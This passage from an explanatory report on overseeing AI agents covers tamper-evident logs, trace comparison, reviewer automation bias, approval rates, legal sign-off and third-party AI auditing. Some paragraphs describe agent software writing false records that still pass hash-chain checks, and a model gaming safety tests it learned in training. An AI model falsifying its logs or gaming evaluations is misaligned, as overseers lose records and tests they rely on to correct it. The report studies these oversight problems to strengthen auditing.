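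Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which have so many possible fingerprints that nobody can feasibly find a different record that matches an existing fingerprint. The weakness at the end of the chain remains. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a research design for controlling what agents may do, addresses it by giving the operator the latest fingerprint to store in an outside system. The design also erases old personal data without breaking the chain, because the fingerprints are computed from digests of the content, not the text itself. This would help an insurer that had to delete a customer's details but still wanted to prove that it had made a decision.

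Bindschaedler and colleagues publish one fingerprint for each batch of 100 events on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. They put the cost at $2.30 for 100,000 events, which would cover a month of the insurer's claims at ten events each. They think publishing to a blockchain is worthwhile mainly for organisations that have not agreed in advance on a neutral record-keeper. They say a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits. In their simulated tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms.

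None of this ensures that the first version of a record is true. If the agent had fetched only one document but its software had recorded 2 from the start, the fingerprints would have been 27, 78 and 31, and an outside copy of the 31 would have matched a false log. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that their recorder protects the events it receives but can't guarantee that it receives them all.

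Dai and colleagues tested this with aider, another programming agent. They added a hash chain to aider's records and altered its software to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

They also examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log that allowed only additions, and one of those added a checksum of its own. A language model made these judgements, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16.

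### Comparing two records

Traces are good for finding out what went wrong. In Dai and colleagues' main experiment, three language models that read programming agents' traces identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs. When given only the finished code, none identified it in more than 17%. This supports the ordinary use of observability software, including products in which a model reads the traces.

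Readers were much worse at judging whether the record itself was sound. The researchers made one change to each of 115 records. The model that best distinguished altered records from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. The models also overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence rested on anything beyond the agent's own words.

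Software did far better when it could compare the agent's record with a log kept outside the agent's software. Entries that appeared only in the outside log pointed to omissions, while those only in the agent's record pointed to inventions. In runs with a model not used when writing the rules, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records. The experiment covered fourteen programming tasks in a controlled environment where the outside log captured everything. Results would probably be worse at a company with many systems and a few forgotten connections, where the outside log may be incomplete.

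The insurer's bank already keeps a second record of its payments. The insurer could check that every payment in the bank's record has a trace, and that every trace of a payment matches one in the bank's record. A payment without a trace would mean a trace was missing or somebody else had paid from the same account. In Zhao's invented case, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the mail system shows four. The email account is shared, so the firm still can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth.

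Zhao concludes that one well-documented exception can disprove a statement such as "a person approved every payment", but proving it requires evidence that no payment is missing from the records. A buyer told that a product's logs are complete and tamper-proof should therefore ask which record the agent doesn't write. Comparing the trace with the bank's record still wouldn't have caught the carpet mistake, since both show £900.

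An independent supplier can provide such a second record by running a gateway on its own servers. If the insurer hosts the supplier's gateway instead, and the insurer's engineers can change the stored records, outsiders must again take the insurer's word. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that even a log that reveals tampering requires outsiders to trust the operator if the operator also runs the log.

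### What surveys of the tools found

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues studied any tool that people used, or could use, to audit AI, including tools that weren't commercial software. They began with 148 tools in August 2022 and expanded the list to 390 by September 2023. The 2025 version of the study counts 435, but the figures here come from the earlier version. The researchers also held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms.

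The researchers sorted the tools by the stage of an audit they support. Setting standards had the most tools, with 184, followed by measuring performance, with 116. Only 43 tools helped to discover harms or decide which systems to investigate, and 13 helped people press for change after an audit. Two helped to communicate results, both by displaying data, and the researchers found no public registry of audit reports.

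Even the stages with many tools drew complaints. Only 8% of the tools for standards included code or data, and some practitioners found the checklists too vague to use. Tools for measuring performance mostly covered fairness and explaining models, and often did not test whether the system worked at all. They were also more often proprietary (30%, compared with 22% of all tools), which makes it harder for outsiders to check their methods.

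Getting usable data was a bigger obstacle. Journalists wrote their own programs to collect it from websites, but these kept breaking. One government auditor said that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant, yet the researchers found no tools for managing audit data. Three-quarters of the tools that gave access to a company's internal information came from businesses, and some auditors feared that companies would share only what suited them. If those gaps persist, the insurer's auditor would have little help getting the claims needed to calculate an error rate, despite having plenty of ways to calculate it.

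The study's search ended before most of the agents described above were on sale, and it covered mainly English-language tools from Western organisations. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop summary of the research, still lists discovering harms, communicating results and supporting advocacy as neglected, but it draws on the same interviews.

A newer survey, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025), sorted 226 tools, drawn mainly from academic papers, by the people they serve and the stage of an AI system's life they address. Most served designers and developers while they prepared data or built models. Far fewer served an organisation's leaders, the staff who deploy a system, or the people it affects. Much of this work is therefore of little use to an insurer that buys a finished agent. The survey used Ojewale, Steed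 and colleagues' list as one of its sources, so the two surveys overlap.

Only 36.3% of the 226 tools came with any sign that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective, and even a hypothetical case study counted. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) examined 37 publications that discussed evaluations of such tools and found that most focused on usability and paid little attention to whether the tools changed how people developed AI. A supplier might therefore know that claims handlers like its dashboard without knowing whether they make fewer mistakes with it.

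Some tools also recommend poor measures. *Risky Analysis*, a December 2023 report by Kaye and Dixon for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, reviewed 18 governance tools in detail. Seven of them mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that researchers had shown to be unsuitable for many AI systems. Two of the three, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues found that SHAP was the most popular performance tool in their collection on the code-sharing site GitHub, but they cite warnings in the research that people easily misuse it.

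The other measure was the four-fifths rule from the 1978 US guidelines on hiring, which treats a group's selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination. Suppose the insurer's agent pays 90% of claims from one district and 75% from another. The second rate is 83% of the first, so the agent passes. But if the second district sends 2,000 claims, the agent refuses 300 more of them than it would at the first district's rate. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as more claims for uninsured damage, but the insurer can't use the rule to find out whether there is.

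Kaye and Dixon reviewed only 18 tools and concentrated on those that governments and international bodies had published or promoted, so the 39% is not an estimate of how many commercial products are faulty. Still, the same measures circulate among companies. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* noted that Microsoft, IBM and Google had developed or distributed some of the techniques, while also building AI systems that such techniques measure. Kaye and Dixon's notes cite a 2023 guide to the 80% rule from Giskard, which sells software for testing AI. *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* (Kaye, 2025), a later study of governance tools in Canada, Chile and Singapore, concluded that tools need proper assessment before release, but that some of their faults may come to light only once people use them.

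## Who supplies the people who check AI outputs, and how well do they check?

A review checkpoint can hold the £900 carpet payment until a person decides, but the insurer still has to find that person and pay for their time. It could use its own claims handlers, buy hours from an outside firm, or ask a licensed professional to sign for the result. These reviewers differ in how much they know about insurance and what they stand to lose if they miss a mistake.

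### Where reviewers come from

The insurer's own claims handlers know its policies and can look up a customer's file or call the plumber. The consultancy BCG recommends reviewers with relevant experience, such as a skilled claims adjuster for insurance claims. Banks also use their own staff. In Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, George C. Lee of Goldman Sachs said the bank uses human "checkers", especially for sensitive workflows.

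However, handlers answer to managers who may have bought the agent to save time. BCG warns that efficiency targets can push staff into cursory reviews, even if nobody intends this, and that reviewers often have to go through tedious steps to justify a rejection.

Large cloud platforms used to supply outside reviewers, but several of those services have closed. Google Cloud withdrew its human review service for documents, which had offered reviewers based in India, after 16 January 2025. *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* describes a similar service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Augmented AI sends people a random sample of AI outputs or those in which the model has low confidence. AWS closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026. Amazon then shut Mechanical Turk, its online marketplace for small tasks, on 30 September, according to its notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*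 (2026). That removed one of Augmented AI's three sources of reviewers and left existing customers with their own employees and outside vendors.

Some vendors still advertise hourly prices. AWS Marketplace's *Human Review Services by iMerit* lists $6.48 an hour for full-time staff working shifts in India, Bhutan and the United States. AWS Marketplace's *Human Review Services by Pripton* lists $5.00 an hour. AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI* gives examples in which the platform adds three cents for each document page reviewed, or two cents after the first 100,000 pages in a month. iMerit's listing relies on Augmented AI to connect customers with its reviewers, so an insurer without an existing account would need another arrangement.

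The work iMerit describes is mostly labelling images and text and extracting data from documents. Someone with that experience could confirm that the plumber's invoice says £900. To decide whether the policy covers a slow leak, they would also need training in the insurer's rules, which the hourly price doesn't show.

Toloka, which supplies human experts to AI developers, also sells a service called Tendem. Toloka says an AI agent can use it to call on an expert when the agent's confidence is low or a rule requires it. Tendem has no subscription and quotes a price for each task before work begins, according to AI Agent Store (2026). Toloka's *Tendem* (2025) compared the service with freelancers and with AI agents working alone on 94 tasks. It reports better and faster results than either, at an operating cost similar to that of using people alone. Toloka was testing its own product, and the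 test measured the quality of finished tasks, so it doesn't show how many of an agent's mistakes the experts would catch.

Licensed professionals face a personal risk that most reviewers don't. A court can punish a lawyer who signs a filing that cites invented cases, and a doctor who signs a report can be held liable for it. This gives them a strong reason to check, but they may still miss mistakes.

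### What 500 hours of review would catch

If the insurer's reviewers spent three minutes on each claim instead of the five assumed earlier, they would need 500 hours to read all 10,000. If they caught 60% of the 200 errors, they would stop 120 and let 80 through. A random 10% sample would take 50 hours and contain about 20 errors, and they would catch about 12 of them.

With either method, reviewers find roughly one error every four hours. The sample costs less because it leaves 188 errors uncorrected. The insurer can still use it to estimate how often the agent is wrong, but the estimate would be too low because reviewers miss some errors. They would find 12 errors in 1,000 claims and report an error rate of 1.2%, when the true rate is 2%.

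Reviewers also make new mistakes. A full review would include 9,800 correct recommendations, and if reviewers wrongly overturned 1% of them, they would create 98 errors while removing 120. If they wrongly overturned more than about 1.2%, the review would add more errors than it removed. The insurer might still accept this if the new errors were small overpayments and the ones removed were refusals that left families without a habitable home.

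### How reviewers perform in experiments

The 60% is an assumption, and experiments suggest that the real figure could be much lower. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. A handler would make the first kind of error by approving the carpet payment, and the second by missing a forged invoice that the agent hadn't flagged.

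Experience helps radiologists catch AI errors, but even very experienced ones can miss most of them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, each with an AI suggestion. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

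The suggestions were wrong in 30% of cases, so these radiologists had far more chances to notice that the AI was unreliable than a claims handler would if the error rate were 2%. The advice coming from an AI may also be only part of the problem. The same paper cites an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who wrote all the advice themselves and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made people's answers significantly worse whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

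*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran to study discrimination. The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers and decide how much of a loan to repay, and used the results to train AI models that predicted how well an applicant would do. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

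In the experiment, 460 professionals decided alone. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the two groups with recommendations which model they had, and warned the "generic" group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

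The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Those who decided without a model tended to favour women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it turned into discrimination against women. The generic model also increased discrimination against Italians. The fair model did not remove bias based on nationality.

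However, these professionals chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the two grades were two steps apart. Most would have earned more by always following either model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. People can apparently ignore much of a machine's good advice and still be influenced by its biases. In the insurer's case, this would mean overturning some of the 9,800 correct recommendations while missing many of the 200 wrong ones.

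EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Interviews with 13 participants suggested some reasons. Participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

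A hiring experiment at the University of Washington suggests that people follow AI advice much more often. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. They followed the biased recommendations 90% of the time, according to Norton (2026) in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. But the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so nothing in their applications contradicted the AI. The carpet claim should be easier to check, provided that the handler sees both the invoice, which describes a slow leak, and the policy, which excludes slow leaks.

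Small details of the software can also affect how well people check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. The insurer's handlers would probably stop fewer errors if their screen let them approve with one click but required a written reason for each rejection. The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, says it may depend on the task, so giving handlers five minutes instead of three might not help much.

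### What an approval rate can show

The largest recent body of data on approvals comes from Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic suspects that many users click through by reflex, a habit that its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

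A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. A perfect reviewer of the insurer's claims would approve 98% of the agent's recommendations, because 98% are right. A reviewer who caught 60% of the errors and made no new ones would approve 98.8%, and one who approved everything without reading it would approve 100%. Interpreting Claude Code's 97% approval rate would require knowing how many of the requests should have been refused.

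BCG recommends comparing the rejection rate with the error rate found in testing. If testing suggests that 20% of outputs are wrong but reviewers reject only 5%, the review is probably failing, or the system has changed. Matching rates are weaker evidence that the review works. If a reviewer rejected 200 of the insurer's claims at random, the rejection rate would match the 2% error rate, but only about four of those claims would contain an error.

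Approval rates also leave out actions that the software never shows to anyone. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission requests switched off. In earlier figures from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

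The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is plausible for programming, where people can often undo a mistake, but an interruption after the insurer's bank had sent the £900 would come too late. Some interruptions also have little to do with oversight, as users stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17% of cases, and because they already had enough help in another 7%.

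The same study estimated that 73% of tool calls made through Anthropic's API involved a person in some way. A model made that estimate from the text of individual calls, and Anthropic can't see what its customers' staff do afterwards, so the figure may miss some reviews. It also doesn't show whether the people involved read anything.

Planted errors directly test whether reviewers pay attention. For the announcement about auto mode, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. A claims handler who spends three minutes on each claim would reach the fiftieth after about two and a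 half hours.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also had no code of their own at risk. A dangerous command is a different mistake from a misread insurance policy, so the insurer couldn't expect either rate to apply to its claims. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

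The insurer could run a similar test by adding 50 claims with known errors to the queue. If handlers caught 30, the best estimate of their catch rate would be 60%, though with so few claims the true rate could easily be between 46% and 74%. BCG suggests telling reviewers when they miss a planted error and thinks this often keeps them alert, but gives no supporting figures.

### Whether selection or judging first does better

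The insurer could respond to these results by sending people only the riskiest of the 10,000 claims, or by having them decide each claim before seeing the agent's recommendation. The table compares these options using invented catch rates. It assumes that the riskiest tenth of claims contains half of the errors, and that deciding first takes six minutes a claim and catches 80% of errors.

| Method | Claims reviewed | Hours | Errors among them | Errors caught |
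|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 120 |
| Random tenth | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 12 |
| Riskiest tenth | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 60 |
| Riskiest tenth, judged first | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

Risk-based selection catches five times as many errors as random sampling in the same 50 hours, but it leaves the other 100 errors unread, and the gain depends on how well the software recognises risk. Augmented AI and Tendem can trigger human review when the system's confidence is low. In the carpet claim, the agent never retrieved the exclusion clause, so it might have been too confident to trigger a review.

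Selecting claims for review might keep reviewers more alert, since one claim in ten would be wrong instead of one in fifty. But this may not be enough, because the radiologists did badly even though three suggestions in ten were wrong.

There is better evidence for judging first. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely too much on AI less often when they decide before seeing its recommendation, but it gives no catch rate that the insurer could use. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public identified something themselves, then saw advice and could change their answer. The rate of switching to follow incorrect advice was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Judging first evidently doesn't stop everyone from following bad advice, but most people didn't follow it. The experiment tested only whether people follow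 wrong advice, so it provides little evidence about problems that both the person and the machine overlook.

The extra time may still be worth it. In the table, judging first takes 50 more hours than ordinary review of the same risky claims and catches 20 more errors. If the insurer instead spent those hours reviewing a random thousand of the remaining claims, its handlers would catch about seven more errors. On these assumptions, judging first does better if it raises the catch rate from 60% to above about 67%. The insurer could measure whether it does by planting the same errors in both kinds of queue.

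Explanations are a cheaper remedy, but unreliable. *Trusting the Tool* says they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For the carpet claim, the insurer could show the invoice and the exclusion clause side by side. BCG suggests having the system list the evidence for and against its answer. That wouldn't have helped here if the agent had written the list, because it had never seen the clause. The software would have to fetch the exclusions for every claim, whether or not the agent requested them.

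### When a professional signs

On 9 April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), a letter to the judge dated nine days later, admits that the motion contained AI "hallucinations", a term it uses for invented citations, misquotations and sources that don't exist. The firm requires its lawyers to complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and the training tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Nobody followed the firm's AI policy for this motion, and its separate review of legal citations also missed the invented ones. Lawyers at another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, alerted Sullivan & Cromwell to the problem.

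The citation review also missed mistakes that the firm thought people had made, so the failure wasn't peculiar to AI. We can't tell from one bad filing how many mistakes the review normally catches. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype*, writes that a database of similar incidents grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Many of those entries involve people without lawyers, and the total would rise as AI use grew even if lawyers checked as carefully as before.

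Courts have an advantage over the insurer because the opposing side has a strong reason to look up every citation. A customer who wrongly receives £900 for a carpet has little reason to complain. A customer whose claim is wrongly refused might complain, but only if they realise the refusal was a mistake.

Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion piece on a European Commission forum, goes much too far in treating the Sullivan & Cromwell case as proof that human review can't work. But its phrase "human-as-shield" describes a real danger. Its example is a radiologist who signs off a thousand AI readings in a shift. Over eight hours, that would leave about 29 seconds for each, yet the signature would still make the radiologist legally liable. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites Elish's work on "moral crumple zones", which likens the "liability sponge" mentioned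 earlier to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Who takes the blame can depend on who is willing to accept it. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who signed Sullivan & Cromwell's letter, took responsibility. In a Delaware case described in *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026), a corrected brief instead attributed "the oversight to a paralegal's review" and left some of the false statements of law in place. A court can also consider more than who signed a filing. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but not on the local counsel, who had received the filing at the last minute but still accepted responsibility.

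The insurer's handlers could end up in a similar position. At three minutes a claim, each would decide 160 claims in an eight-hour day, about three of them wrong. A handler who caught 60% of the errors, far more than Anthropic's testers managed, would still approve about 26 wrong decisions in 20 working days. The audit trail would show the handler's name beside each, although the insurer had set the pace and chosen what appeared on the screen.

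## Who audits AI systems from outside, and who pays them?

An outside auditor could examine how the insurer itself contributed to those wrong decisions that carry the handler's name, including through the pace of work and the design of the screen. But the insurer would probably choose and pay the auditor, and an auditor who hopes for more work from the same client has a reason to be lenient.

### How many firms sell assurance in Britain

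DSIT estimated in 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain, and sorted them into four groups.

| Type of firm | Number | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms, which also sell other things | 182 | 35% |
| Specialists in AI assurance | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

The count covers advice, training and procedures as well as software for testing AI systems, so a consultancy that runs workshops on AI risk counts the same as a firm that re-examines an insurer's claims. DSIT left out charities, universities and research institutes because they don't sell commercial services, although some of the best-known outside evaluators of AI are non-profits.

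Developers make up 43% of the firms, but their share of the work could be very different. Specialists are 16% of the firms but generate an estimated £360 million, or about 36%, of the £1.01 billion that the market adds to the economy. That averages roughly £4.3 million per specialist, compared with £1.5 million for each of the other firms. Developers and specialists together employ 96% of the estimated 12,572 workers. The other 215 firms share the remaining 500 or so, so assurance is probably a sideline for most of them. These totals don't separate developers' checks on their own models from work for other companies, or show how many independent audits took place.

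The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) repeats the figure of 524 but also gives an estimate of 161 assurance firms based in Britain. It describes independent firms as a relatively small part of the market. Buyers would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but none comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

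As further evidence of poor quality, the government cites a World Privacy Forum finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. The figure appears to come from Kaye and Dixon's review of 18 tools, so it is weak evidence about the 524 firms.

Assurance firms told the government that they had trouble finding staff with the full range of skills needed, which may include machine learning, law, governance and technical standards. They also had trouble getting information from the companies they assessed. Some companies wanted to protect commercial secrets or prioritized releasing products, and others didn't know what an assessor required and feared sharing too much.

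The government's main response was a planned consortium to work towards an AI assurance profession. In its first year, the consortium was to draft a voluntary code of ethics, help define the skills assessors need, and list the information each kind of assessment requires. Certification or registration of individuals would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. The government considered certifying audit methods or accrediting firms instead, but judged the market too immature. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026. These measures could make auditors more competent and better informed, but the client would still choose and pay them.

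### How a client can weaken an audit

An auditor checking whether the agent errs in 2% of cases would need a definition of an error, access to the insurance claims, enough knowledge to judge them, and freedom to publish the findings. The insurer can weaken all four without asking anyone to lie.

A company could limit what an audit finds by setting its criteria. Suppose the insurer asks for an audit only of the claims that its handlers reviewed. If 2% of the agent's recommendations were wrong and the handlers caught 60% of those errors without adding new ones, the auditor would find an error rate of 0.8%. That figure would be correct, but it would not cover the £900 carpet payment or any other unreviewed claim. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to define their own measures instead of only confirming the company's.

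Access is harder for an outsider to judge. The insurer could hand over only the claims with complete traces and leave out those with gaps, where its software might have failed. An auditor could check the files against the bank's list of payments if the contract gave it the list, but an auditor who expects to bid for next year's work may not insist on getting it.

The insurer could also hire an auditor who knows data protection well but has little knowledge of insurance. DSIT cites a study by British regulators that found smaller providers tend to offer more hands-off audits of governance, while larger ones tend to examine a system's whole life cycle. A hands-off auditor might confirm that the insurer has a written rule for reviewing refusals without checking any refused claims.

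Whoever chooses which audits to publish can mislead readers even when every auditor is honest and able. Suppose the insurer hires three auditors, each of whom checks a random 500 claims, and publishes only the lowest error rate. If the true error rate is 2%, each auditor would find about ten errors, give or take three, and the lowest rate would average about 1.5%. A customer who read the published audit would have no way of knowing about the other two.

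To prevent this kind of shopping around, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they examine, and to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. These rules make conflicts of interest visible and limit some of their effects. An experiment in India went further by having someone other than the client choose and pay the auditor.

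### What happened when polluting factories stopped choosing their auditors

Industrial plants in the state of Gujarat hired private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state's regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* describes a two-year field experiment in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided plants into two groups. Plants in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Separate technicians repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the randomly assigned auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

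Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful form of air pollution, when 59% really did, according to Duflo and colleagues. This means that most of the plants reported as compliant were over the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing a convenient number and not simply measuring badly.

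Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants then cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much pollution varied between plants). The second result is more valuable because it shows that changing how auditors worked led the companies to behave better, while most evidence about AI oversight tools concerns whether people can use them.

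Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and how their work was re-checked, all at the same time, so the main comparison can't show how much each change contributed. A buyer who copied only the central fund might get a much smaller improvement.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Auditing the insurer's claims agent is fairly similar to auditing a factory chimney, because a second auditor can decide the same 500 claims again and compare the answers, much as the technicians in Gujarat repeated the pollution readings. A group of insurers could pay into a fund, let a neutral body assign the auditors, and spend part of the money on re-checks. Experienced handlers would sometimes disagree about a claim, so the comparison would be less exact than comparing pollution readings, but an auditor who reported an error rate of 0.5% when the true rate was 2% would still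 stand out.

The most advanced AI models are harder to audit. The auditors in Gujarat had a legal limit on pollution and an accepted way to measure it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nothing comparable exists for the risk that people lose control of AI systems. AI companies don't make standard claims about this risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and a model may do well on a safety test because it learned in training to game such tests. Having a second auditor re-check an audit would be of limited use if both relied on the same unreliable test.

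AI models are also developing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Random assignment would be difficult too, because it needs a pool of auditors who could each do the job, and few organisations can examine an advanced model from the inside. The factories in Gujarat also had a regulator that received the reports, whereas an AI company that volunteers for an audit can usually withdraw.

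None of this makes the old Gujarat system a better model for AI. Auditors in any field can want to keep a client, and vague criteria make it easier to give that client the benefit of the doubt. But the gap between 7% and 59% comes from one industry in one state, so AI auditors may not miss violations at the same rate.

Some researchers are trying to write criteria that different assessors could share. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) describes a process in which an assessor identifies and interviews the people responsible for each stage of an AI system, and scores both the system and how those people built it against a list of good practices. The assessor then writes a report in a fixed format, including recommendations. An assessor of the insurer's agent would interview the manager who set the £1,000 limit as well as count errors.

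The researchers tried the process on two real systems, a large company's tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. The results suggested that the process was usable and could find problems specific to each system, but assessors needed flexibility and had to be brought in at the right time. This evidence is early because the researchers tested their own design and did not try to show that a better process leads to better outcomes.

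Kim and colleagues also present assurance as constructive and potentially voluntary, unlike an audit, which looks for violations. Staff may speak more openly to an assessor who has come to help. But a voluntary process depends on an organisation wanting to know about its faults, and the factories in Gujarat preferred auditors who didn't find faults.

### Proposals for auditing the leading AI companies

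The insurer can't inspect the model inside its claims agent, so it relies on what the developer says. Brundage and colleagues propose audits of developers, covering misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including AI systems it uses only internally. An auditor might need to see inside the model, study how the company trained it and allocated computing power, read records of safety decisions, and interview staff.

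One proposal describes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. Level 1, the recommended minimum for advanced AI generally, matches the best current practice and still relies heavily on information from the company. Level 2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies. At this level, auditors see more non-public information and take less on trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

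Brundage and colleagues leave open who should pay auditors, but they call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public reviews of the quality of audits. They propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would serve part of the purpose that the repeat measurements served in Gujarat.

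Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or might gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. Their experience helps them judge what access an auditor needs, but their employers' possible gain is a reason for people who wouldn't do the audits to test the case for more auditing.

By September 2026 the debate had moved on to "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks or months with much the same access as its employees. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model shortly before release isn't enough, because the model can cause harm inside the company long before then. The risk also depends on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo Research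 says that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem behind a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that companies start these assessments now and cover at least how they monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether their models' goals match what the developers intended. The assessments should be continuous, and evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate serious findings.

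Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators' work centre on trying to confirm or refute the developer's safety claims, which is close to what a financial auditor does. Cotra's objection applies here, because the method works only if companies make claims precise enough to refute. "Our model is safe to use internally" is too vague, unlike an insurer's "2% of decisions". Apollo Research says it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies adopted the idea. It also warns that these evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or staff, or if the company ignores their findings.

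### What METR has tried

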